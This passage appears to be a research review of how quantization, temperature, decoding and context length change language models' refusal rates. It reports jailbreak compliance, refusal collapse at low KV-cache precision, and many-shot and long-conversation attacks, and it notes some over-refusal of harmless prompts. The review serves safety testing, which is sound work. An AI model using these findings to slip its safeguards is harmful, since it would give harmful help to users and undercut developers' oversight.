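The entries are changes in compliance in percentage points. Kaya concludes that the direction of the change depends on the specific rounding error. If only the size of the error mattered, compliance in the shuffled and Gaussian models would have moved in the same direction as in the actual build. The average change across those models was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama. Scaling the actual error changed compliance almost in proportion, and mirroring the error reversed the direction of the change.

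This is good evidence for Qwen2.5 and somewhat weaker evidence for Llama. For Llama, the part of the effect that reverses with the error is −7.0 (half the difference between −10.3 and +3.7), and the part that stays the same is −3.3 (half their sum), so up to a third of the effect may be a general response to disturbance. The shuffled errors also produced almost half of the actual shift on average. Neither mirrored model differed significantly from the original by itself, and six random models per test give only a rough estimate of what random errors do. One of Llama's Gaussian models raised compliance by 6.5 points, so random noise can also change refusals, though not in a consistent direction.

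Because the pattern matters, two builds with the same number of bits can behave differently. Kaya ran the same two tests on other builds:

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit round-to-nearest | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
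| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

A round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5 with smaller groups raised harmful output by 4.1 points, even though it used the same 5.00 bits per weight as Q4_K_M. The extra bits therefore don't explain why Q4_K_M had no clear effect.

Kadadekar and Kaya agree that Q4_K_M changes refusals little, but their results for the other methods conflict. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate was 21 percentage points lower with Kadadekar's GPTQ build, while Kaya's GPTQ build complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original model. The two studies used different prompts and different software to make and run the builds, so "GPTQ" is also too broad to define a level.

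A third study, *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), also found changes in both directions. Given 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-4B fulfilled 44 at 16 bits, 57 with plain 4-bit weights and 33 with AWQ, but differences of 11 to 13 requests could easily be chance. With plain 4-bit weights, the share fulfilled by the smaller Qwen3-1.7B rose much more, from 57% to 78%. However, 42% of those replies were so repetitive that Agnihotri and colleagues classed them as incoherent, which makes the rise a poor estimate of additional harm.

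### Thresholds in the KV cache

Weight quantization changed refusals by about 10 points or less in Kaya's 4-bit round-to-nearest builds. Rounding the cache can remove nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They counted how many of the 16-bit cache's refusals became compliance at lower precision. Five of the models show how much the results vary:

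| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |

Across the eleven models, refusals began to collapse anywhere from 6 bits to 2, so no low bit width was safe for all of them. Gemma-2 kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 of 18 at 5 bits.

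As with weights, the threshold depends on how the software rounds. If all the channels (positions) in the cache vectors share a rounding grid, the channel with the widest range sets the step size. A channel with a tenth of that range then has 100 times the error variance it would have on its own grid, because variance grows with the square of the step size. KIVI, another cache quantizer, gives each key channel its own grid. At 2 bits, it cut the share of refusals Gemma-2 lost from 91.8% to 2.9%, but Qwen still lost 62.1%.

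Some 8-bit caches can also reduce refusals. FP8 formats divide eight bits between an exponent, which sets the range, and a fraction, which sets how finely values are spaced. Xu and colleagues tested two such formats by serving Qwen on vLLM with 100 harmful requests. Qwen lost 7 of its 99 refusals with three fraction bits and 30 with two. On the full set of requests, a simulated uniform 8-bit grid lost only 0.2% of refusals.

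### Why perplexity can miss the change

Engineers often check a quantized model by measuring its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on a reference text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Xu and colleagues argue that perplexity can fail to reveal a large drop in refusals. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals when quantized to 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

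This example is weaker than it looks. Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests at 16 bits and 322 at 4 bits. About 50 refusals became compliance, but about 44 other requests moved the other way, so the overall refusal rate hardly changed. Kaya's 8-bit comparison shows that a small disturbance can cause many flips in both directions. The other models give a more useful test of perplexity:

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity relative to 16 bits | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Refusal rate at lower precision |
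|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 1.03 times | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 1.26 times | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 4.8 times | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 9.1 times | 93.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 335 times | 99.0% | 8.1% |

A perplexity check would easily have caught the problems with Gemma-2 and DeepSeek, but perplexity doesn't reliably predict lost refusals. Yi's refusal rate fell 17 points with a fairly small rise in perplexity, while Llama's didn't fall despite a much larger rise. In a subtler case involving weights, Kaya found that half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points but raised perplexity on the original model's own harmless replies by only about 0.5%.

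Xu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose an activation vector h has d dimensions, and refusal depends on a part of it, h_S, with only r dimensions. If rounding adds noise of variance σ² to every dimension, the signal-to-noise ratios are

whole vector: ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

refusal part: ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

α is the refusal part's average energy per dimension divided by the whole vector's. If α is 0.01, the refusal part's signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower than the whole vector's. Perplexity reflects the whole vector, so it could stay stable even when the noise is much larger than the refusal part.

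The explanation is plausible, but it depends on α being small. The derivation shows that a small number of dimensions is not enough by itself. Xu and colleagues assume that α is between 0.001 and 0.01 because those values would account for the gap they observed.

Their account of the sudden collapse is also incomplete. They give each refused prompt a margin m, its distance from the boundary between refusing and complying. If random noise of size σ shifts the prompt, it crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When many prompts have similar margins, they cross at about the same noise level. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps 7/3 as wide. If all of Gemma-2's prompts had the same margin and 0.8% crossed at 3 bits, the formula gives about 15% at 2 bits. No set of margins could give more than 50%, because random noise is as likely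 to push a prompt away from the boundary as towards it. The observed 91.8% means that either the rounding error pushed consistently towards compliance or Gemma-2 broke down more generally. Its huge rise in perplexity at 2 bits makes a general breakdown quite likely.

### Choosing precision levels

An experiment on combinations should treat each build as a separate category. Treating precision as a number, with 4 bits halfway between 2 and 6, assumes a smooth trend that these studies do not support. Averaging over builds can also hide changes in opposite directions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the change was +6.2 points with round-to-nearest and −1.2 with Q4_K_M, which average to +2.5. For each build, the tester should record the method, the software and its version, the group size, the actual bits per weight and any sample text used to make it.

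The tested levels also need to fall on both sides of any threshold. Comparing 8-bit and 3-bit caches on Gemma-2 would show an effect of 0.8 points, which might suggest that lowering cache precision is harmless, but comparing 3-bit and 2-bit caches would show an effect of 91 points. Testing Qwen at 4 and 2 bits would even suggest that lower precision helps, because the model had already collapsed at 4 bits. Poorly chosen levels can also hide interactions. If a higher temperature matters only when the model is close to its threshold, testing two precision levels far above that threshold will show no interaction between temperature and precision.

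To find a large drop in refusals, the tester can run a short pilot that fixes the other settings and sends about 100 harmful requests at each available precision. The drop may occur at a different precision when other settings change, so it makes sense for the full test to include a precision level on either side of it and, if possible, one close to it. The levels should still include the builds that operators use, even if a 2-bit cache would produce a more dramatic result.

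For weights, a useful minimum is to test the 16-bit original, an 8-bit build as a null comparison, and two 4-bit builds made by different methods. The 8-bit build shows how many responses flip between refusal and compliance without a real change in the refusal rate. Comparing the two 4-bit builds shows whether a result comes from the bit width or from one particular build. Testing these four builds instead of just one 16-bit and one 4-bit build doubles the size of a full factorial design, from 32 configurations to 64 when there are four other settings at two levels each.

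## How do temperature, decoding method and context length change refusals?

Quantization changes the scores that a model computes for each token, while temperature and decoding method change how the engine uses those scores to pick a token. According to Howard and colleagues, an early study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues in 2023 found that changing decoding settings such as temperature could alone substantially raise the rate of harmful answers. Later studies have measured the effect at particular temperatures.

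### Temperature and unstable labels

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that start the random draw) at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen turned off top-p and top-k so that neither filter altered the effect of temperature. The table gives the share of requests whose label differed between seeds at the same temperature.

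| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average rise comes between temperatures 0 and 0.3. A tester who treats 0.3 as nearly deterministic would miss this.

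Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so small numerical differences in batched inference probably account for many of the flips at temperature 0. Llama gave the same text with all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%. The judge also gave mixed labels to identical replies, on nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply five times. The 19.4% at temperature 1 therefore includes some noise unrelated to temperature.

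Flip rates also depend on how replies are labelled and which requests are tested. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, an average of 24.9% of requests had at least one flip. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the figure falls to 11.4%. Copyright requests were especially unstable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 80% of the replies had the same label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and no self-harm requests. A test set with few copyright requests would probably show a smaller effect of temperature.

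The compliance rate did not rise with the number of flips. It was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, whereas Larsen's other counts imply an average of about 6% across the four temperatures. Larsen suggests that the text at temperature 1.0 may have been too incoherent to answer the request, which is plausible because no filter removed unlikely tokens. Some replies may also have moved from full to partial compliance.

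Larsen also calculated how often a single reply's label matches the majority label of the five replies at that temperature. This analysis covers only Llama 3.1 8B and uses a different judge.

| Temperature | One reply | Majority of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because the reply being checked is also one of the five that decide the majority. The majority label is also a questionable target for a safety test, because it can hide the occasional failures that sampling causes. If a model answers a harmful request one time in five, the majority label is still a refusal. One reply per request gives an unbiased estimate of the average harmful output rate at that temperature, but repeated replies are still needed to find out which requests are risky.

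### Why better truncation can increase harm

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they took the prompts that it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies at each of three temperatures. At temperature 2.0, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals on average. The risk looks larger when the tester asks whether any of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal:

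| Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Even at temperature 1.0, within the range of typical defaults, the figure reaches 17% for two models. For Qwen2.5, most of the exposure is already present when sampling ten times at temperature 1.0, and doubling the temperature raises the figure by only about half. For Llama, the same doubling multiplies the figure by five.

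A coherent non-refusal can be harmless, because the models also refused harmless prompts. Qwen3.5 refused 128 of the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a test set that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones. At least 28 of those refusals were therefore of harmless prompts, and answering those prompts would be an improvement.

The results also depend on truncation, the step that discards unlikely tokens before the engine samples. In a pilot with Llama-3.1's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic detector classed 70.5% of replies as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. This fits Roush and colleagues' finding that top-p keeps tens of thousands of tokens at high temperature. Howard and colleagues therefore ran Llama with p-less sampling, which sets its own cutoff from the token probabilities. The text stayed coherent, and 15.6% of the refused prompts got at least one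 coherent non-refusal at temperature 2.0.

With top-p, a tester would find almost no harmful output from Llama at temperature 2.0, because almost none of its text is readable. Better truncation makes high temperatures usable for creative writing, but it also makes harmful output readable. This suggests a strong interaction between temperature and decoding method. Howard and colleagues did not measure this interaction, because they used only one truncation scheme for each model in the main experiment. The differences between models in the table may also come partly from their different truncation schemes.

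Evidence is mixed on whether raising the temperature within the ordinary range makes output more harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7 on 440 unsafe requests, using Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and versions of both fine-tuned on harmless data. The higher temperature always raised average harmfulness in the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect in the Mistral-based ones.

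The Llama result is fairly weak. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each version with different seeds, and the ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped considerably. In the most extreme case, copies that differed only in the training seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests at temperature 0.7. The runs at 0.7 also used min-p at 0.1, so the experiment compares greedy decoding with only one way of sampling. It doesn't show how temperature would affect the scores with another filter or with none.

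None of these three studies covers the largest commercial models, so how temperature affects their refusals remains largely unknown.

### Longer contexts change more than length

Adding text to a prompt usually changes its subject matter, the position of the request and, in a chat, the number of turns. Any of these changes could explain a lower refusal rate in long conversations.

The cleanest test of context length's effect keeps the request fixed and surrounds it with unrelated text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as a control in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They inserted 100 plainly stated harmful requests at random points in text from books and tested 15 models. On average, the models avoided fulfilling 100% of the requests with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Most models barely changed, but Gemini-3-flash fell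 to 72% and then 55%. Excluding that model, the average at 64,000 tokens would be about 97%.

Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully met the harmful request, so these figures are not refusal rates. A reply also counted as safe if the model missed the request, which may have happened fairly often. When they hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% with no added text to 75% at 64,000 tokens.

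Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured refusals directly in tool-using agents. They placed up to 200,000 tokens of random text after each harmful task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The size of Grok's fall is unclear because the abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but the results section describes a halving. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

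Neither change in refusals is a direct measure of safety. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it was probably unable to complete the harmful tasks that it no longer refused. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals. The API providers' safety filters may also have contributed. Testers who vary context length should therefore include harmless tasks at every length.

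The subject of the added text can matter as much as its length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 400 risky instructions with no context, random words, an unrelated document or a related document. All four models were least safe with the related document, while random words and unrelated documents gave similar results. Padding a test with unrelated text may therefore understate the risk when users ask about documents on a harmful subject.

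In a separate test, Lu and colleagues varied the length of related documents. The safety rates of the Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the documents grew. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then stayed almost flat, which suggests that for GPT-4o the presence of related text mattered more than the amount. The test does not fully isolate length, because the shorter versions kept the most relevant passages and the longer ones added text that was less relevant.

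Lu and colleagues' main comparison of short and long prompts also exaggerates the effect of context. A short prompt counts as safe after one safe reply, but a long prompt needs two, one with the instruction before the document and one with it after. GPT-4o mini scored 64.2% on short prompts and 37.1% on long ones. If context had no effect and the two replies were independent, it would still score only 41.2% on long prompts (0.642 squared). The double requirement alone cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 74.2% to 13.4%. Even if its two replies never failed on the same instruction, a failure rate of 25.8% for each would leave 48.4% of cases safe.

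*LongGuard* (2026) separates length from content in another way, by filling the same space with different amounts of unsafe text. It tests guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. As harmless filler grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe samples that the guards detected fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the space, detection fell only from about 85% to about 68%. Most of the loss with harmless filler therefore came from dilution, meaning the shrinking share of unsafe text. Chat models may behave differently. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that their vulnerability depended mainly on context length, even when the added text was meaningless.

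There is very little evidence on how the position of the request affects refusals. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano and Grok got worse at harmful tasks more slowly when the padding came before the task instead of after it, but they did not report refusal rates for the two positions. Lu and colleagues tested both positions but combined the results into one score.

The number of turns is even harder to isolate. Two studies found large increases in unsafe replies:

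- *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by turn 11. It cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause.
- In *TAF-MED* (2026), which covers users who say they intend to treat themselves, unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. The users' messages also changed from turn to turn, so these figures do not show the effect of turns alone.

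By contrast, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one earlier harmless exchange made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) also found that refusals of harmless prompts increased over 20 turns. The context in that test included only each model's last four replies, so a steadily growing context probably did not cause the later increase. Removing the earlier replies left refusal rates fairly similar for three of the models, which suggests that the prompts caused part of the increase.

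The effect of context length on refusals therefore varies in size and direction between models, so no single figure would be a sensible default. None of these studies varies length, subject, position and number of turns independently.

### Settings that switch each other off

Temperature and top-p have no effect under greedy decoding, so some combinations of these settings are duplicates. Testing three decoding methods (greedy, top-p and min-p) at three temperatures gives seven distinct configurations rather than nine, because the three greedy ones are identical. Statisticians say that temperature is nested within decoding method, because it has an effect only under some methods.

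Treating the settings as a full grid wastes runs and distorts the analysis. In this invented example, the entries are harmful output rates:

| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5% | 5% |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 6% | 12% |

The usual formula gives an interaction of 12 − 5 − 6 + 5 = 6 points and a main effect of temperature of 3 points. But the interaction exists only because greedy decoding ignores temperature, which the tester knew beforehand. The main effect is the average of a real 6-point effect and the zero effect that greedy decoding guarantees.

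A similar problem can occur when the engine samples. In the earlier two-token example, the refusal token has 90% of the probability at temperature 1 and 95.8% at temperature 0.7. If the engine applies temperature first, top-p at 0.95 then keeps only that token at temperature 0.7, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. At temperature 0.8, the refusal token has 94.0%, so both tokens survive and the model complies 6% of the time. Low temperatures with strict filters may therefore add configurations that differ very little from greedy decoding.

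The simplest solution is to make each complete decoding recipe one level of a single factor. A workable set has five levels:

- greedy decoding;
- temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95;
- temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.95;
- temperature 0.7 with min-p at 0.1;
- temperature 1.0 with min-p at 0.1.

The filter's name and value belong together because 0.1 means something different in min-p and top-p. The tester can then cross this factor with precision or context length without creating duplicates. The four sampling levels form a small grid, so the tester can estimate the effects of temperature and filter and their interaction. Adding temperature 1.5 would be useful if operators allow it and the judge labels incoherent replies separately.

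A regression can describe the same design. Let S be 0 for greedy decoding and 1 for sampling, t the temperature minus 1, and m 0 for top-p and 1 for min-p. The model for the harmful output rate, or for its log-odds, is

η = β₀ + S(β₁ + β₂t + β₃m + β₄tm)

For greedy decoding, the bracketed part drops out, leaving only β₀. β₁ is the difference between greedy decoding and top-p sampling at temperature 1, β₂ is the effect of temperature under top-p, β₃ is the difference between the filters at temperature 1, and β₄ is the interaction between temperature and filter. This form assumes that the effect of temperature is linear, which cannot be checked with only two temperatures.

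Context length has the same nesting problem, because a prompt with no added text has no subject or position for that text. A single context factor can again avoid meaningless combinations:

| Added text | Subject | Position of the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable |
| 16,000 tokens | Unrelated | End |
| 64,000 tokens | Unrelated | End |
| 64,000 tokens | Unrelated | Start |
| 64,000 tokens | Related | End |

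The third row differs from the second only in length, from the fourth only in position, and from the fifth only in subject. Because these comparisons change one property of the context at a time, they can't show whether position matters more in longer prompts. It makes sense to keep every test to a single turn and study longer conversations separately with scripted messages. If operators use contexts well beyond 64,000 tokens, the longest context tested should match theirs, since Hadeliya and colleagues saw some of the sharpest changes between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

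Five decoding levels, five context levels and the four builds suggested for precision make 100 configurations, or 60 with only the first three context levels. Some models cannot accept the longest prompts, and designs for restricted grids can leave out those combinations. Greedy decoding needs only a few repeats to check for noise, while the sampling levels need several replies per prompt. Detecting an interaction between settings usually takes more replies than measuring a single rate.

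## What have experiments that vary settings together found?

Few published safety tests vary two inference settings at once. The largest tested combinations of weight precision and temperature and found that changing one seldom worsened the other's effect on safety.

### Weight precision and temperature

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families, each at three precisions (16 bits, 8 bits with GPTQ and 4 bits with AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They report 161 of the 162 configurations, so the design is almost a full factorial. A panel of six models labelled about 322,000 replies, or roughly 2,000 per configuration.

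The harmful output rate stayed level or fell in the 4-bit builds of seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures sometimes changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. Among the vulnerable models, the decision flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0.

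Prasad and Pal use a Compound Degradation Index to measure how the settings combine. The index is negative when the joint effect is smaller than expected from the separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative. They conclude that quantization and temperature do not systematically compound, and that standard 8-bit and 4-bit builds can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

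Prasad and Pal's design can't separate the effect of the number of bits from that of the quantization method, because every 8-bit build used GPTQ and every 4-bit build used AWQ. Their mostly neutral result for AWQ also conflicts with Kadadekar's finding that refusal rates fell by at least 10 points in three of five AWQ builds while text quality held up. Prasad and Pal's finding is therefore best read as applying only to the builds they tested.

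The same temperature may also not produce the same randomness in a quantized model. *TempQuant* (2026), a study of accuracy, points out that quantization can change the entropy of the next-token distribution, or how spread out the probabilities are. Choosing a different temperature and top-p for the quantized model can undo much of the quantization error. Nobody seems to have tried this with refusals. If it works there too, part of the apparent effect of precision in a factorial test is really a shift in effective temperature.

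### How to read a sub-additive result

If the index is a difference between rates, its lowest value, −19.5 percentage points, would mean that adding the separate effects overestimates the joint rate of harmful answers by 19.5 points. That would be a clear interaction, though in the direction an operator would prefer. The highest value, +4.5 points, would mean 45 more harmful answers per thousand harmful requests than adding the separate effects would give.

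An index in percentage points also tends to stay small for safe models, because their harmful output rates are low. Suppose a model's harmful output rate is 1% at baseline, 2% with either change alone and 6% with both. The joint rate is twice the 3% expected if the two effects simply added, but the interaction is only +3 points. A small index for a strongly aligned model is therefore weak evidence that the settings don't compound.

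The conclusion can change when effects are measured in log-odds, depending on the direction of the separate effects. When both changes raise the rate and every rate stays below 50%, adding log-odds predicts more harm than adding points, so a result that is sub-additive in points is also sub-additive in log-odds. For example, if a higher temperature alone raised SmolLM3-3B's rate from 18.5% to 25% (an invented figure), adding points would predict 42.5% for both changes together, and adding log-odds would predict about 45%. A joint rate of 40% would be below both predictions.

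The two scales can disagree when quantization lowers the rate, as it did in some of these models. For example, if a model's rate is 20%, and 4-bit weights alone lower it to 10% while a higher temperature alone raises it to 30%, adding points predicts 20% for the combination and adding log-odds predicts 16%. A joint rate of 18% would then be sub-additive in points but super-additive in log-odds. Neither result would be much evidence about a double penalty, since one of the two changes made the model safer.

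The two-token example from the first section suggests why negative values might be common. The entries below are compliance rates for three invented requests, each of which the original model refuses with odds of 9 to 1 at temperature 1.

| Odds of refusing with 4-bit weights | T = 0, original | T = 0, 4-bit | T = 1, original | T = 1, 4-bit | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | +10 |
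| 19 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| 1 to 4 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 80% | −30 |

In the second row, quantization makes the model more cautious, and the interaction is negative. In the third row, quantization makes compliance the more likely answer, so greedy decoding always complies and sampling can only bring some refusals back. The interaction is strongly sub-additive even though the model complies 80% of the time at the higher temperature. A negative index can therefore come from a model that quantization made safer or from one that it badly damaged.

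Averaging can also hide requests on which the settings compound. A test set with three requests like the first row for every one like the third has an average interaction of exactly zero. Changes can cancel out even when only precision varies. In Kaya's forced-start test, switching Llama-3.2-3B to its 4-bit build changed the label on 18.5% of prompts, but the overall harmful output rate did not change.

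Prasad and Pal recognise this problem and recommend that testers report stability over several samples at higher temperatures. These figures should be reported with the number of samples. If every reply to every request has a 14% chance of being harmful, 53% of requests get both harmful and harmless labels over five replies, and 78% do over ten.

The only inference settings the experiment varied were precision and temperature, so it gives no evidence about long contexts or quantized caches. Other conditions can greatly change a build's effect. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the change in compliance for 4-bit Llama shrank from −10.3 points to −1.3 (interval −5.8 to +3.5) when both it and the original model had to continue from a generic compliant opening. The forced opening also raised the original model's compliance, so the two figures have different baselines and are not exactly comparable. Temperature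 can also change how a reply opens, so it could plausibly alter the effect of some builds.

### Quantization under 49 decoding configurations

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested quantized models under many more decoding settings. Q-resafe is their method for restoring refusals after quantization, but their tests of unrepaired AWQ builds are more relevant here. For each harmful request, they generated 49 replies with different temperature, top-k and top-p values. GPT-4 scored the replies, and only the highest-scoring one counted.

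That score cannot show whether settings interact, because it reduces 49 configurations to one result per request. If GPT-4 picked the most harmful reply, the rate would also rise with the number of tries. For example, if each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, about 39% of requests would get at least one harmful reply in 49 tries.

Chen and colleagues' headline comparison also mixes decoding methods. The harmful output rate is 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B with ordinary decoding and 42.4% for its 4-bit build in the test with varied decoding. Much of the increase appears without any quantization, since the original model reaches 18% to 30% in a separate breakdown by decoding setting.

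This breakdown is more useful, because it crosses six decoding settings with precision:

| Decoding setting | Llama-2-7B, 16-bit | Llama-2-7B, 4-bit | Difference in points | Gemma-7B, 16-bit | Gemma-7B, 4-bit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 7.3 | 9.4% | 15.2% | 5.8 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 4.5 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 5.7 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 12.1 | 9.6% | 15.5% | 5.9 |
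| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 16.8 | 9.6% | 15.4% | 5.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 13.0 | 10.1% | 16.6% | 6.5 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 17.3 | 10.4% | 17.9% | 7.5 |

If the settings did not interact on the percentage-point scale, each model's differences would be about equal. Gemma's are nearly equal, but Llama's range from 4.5 to 17.3 points. Llama's differences also vary in log-odds, since quantization multiplies its odds of a harmful answer by between 1.25 and 2.4.

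The evidence for an interaction in Llama is only moderate. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these rates. If they used all 520 AdvBench requests and the replies were independent, the gap between two of Llama's differences would have a standard error of about 4 points. The largest gap, 12.8 points, is about three times that, but it compares the highest and lowest of six values, which makes a large gap more likely by chance. The 2.8-point gap between the two temperatures could easily be chance.

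The paper's text also disagrees with its breakdown. The text attributes the 42.4% to temperature 0.95, but the breakdown lists it under top-p 0.7. The text gives 7.3 points as the largest increase for Llama, but the breakdown contains four larger ones. Llama-2's default temperature is 0.9, so moving to 0.95 can hardly explain the original model's jump from 0.3% to 29.8%. Something else in the test procedure probably changed as well.

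### Cache precision combined with other settings

Xu and colleagues combined a quantized KV cache with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens that the main model, called the verifier, accepts or rejects. When Qwen-2.5-7B was the verifier and used a 4-bit cache, its refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero. The verifier accepted 23.5% of the proposed tokens and the system produced 17.0 tokens per second. Both values are plausible for normal operation, so an operator monitoring only those two would not have noticed the drop in refusals.

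This result does not show that speculative decoding made the collapse worse. The standard method aims to reproduce the verifier's output distribution, so if the verifier has stopped refusing, the output should not contain refusals either. Qwen had already lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits with ordinary greedy decoding, though on a set of prompts with a different baseline. Measuring an interaction would require testing the same prompts with and without speculative decoding at both cache precisions.

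Xu and colleagues also repeated their cache test on four models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, using three seeds. The largest change from greedy decoding was a decrease of 4.66 points, and the largest increase was 0.31 points. Moderate sampling seems to add little to the damage from a low-precision cache, although the test covers only one combination of sampling settings.

In the context-length test, adding between 512 and 8,192 tokens of filler before the request did not systematically worsen the results. This is reassuring for short documents, but operators have the most reason to quantize the cache at around 128,000 tokens, about 16 times the longest context tested.

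One paper reports that multi-turn conversations amplified the damage from a 4-bit cache. Its figures don't show this directly, because both models lost a smaller share of their refusals in conversations than on single requests. Qwen lost 75% in conversations and 90.3% on single requests, while Mistral-7B lost none in conversations and 15.2% on single requests. The two tests used different prompts, so the figures can't show that conversations reduced the damage either.

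The clearest interaction in the study is between the system message and cache precision. Adding safety instructions to the system message helped at 3 and 4 bits. At 2 bits, the instructions lowered the share of refusals lost by 35 points for Mistral-7B but raised it by 10.5 points for Qwen. Because the effect on Qwen changes direction, the interaction would remain whatever scale is used to measure the outcome. Tests that compare cache precisions should therefore use the system message that operators will use.

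### Quantization and long prompts with many examples

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) includes a 30,000-sample experiment that crosses weight quantization with long prompts containing many examples, varying the number of examples and their layout. The models were most vulnerable at the lowest precision, the GGUF type Q2_K. Layout mattered more than prompt length. At Q2_K, one model's harmful output rate was 92% with one layout and 0% with the other, with the same number of examples.

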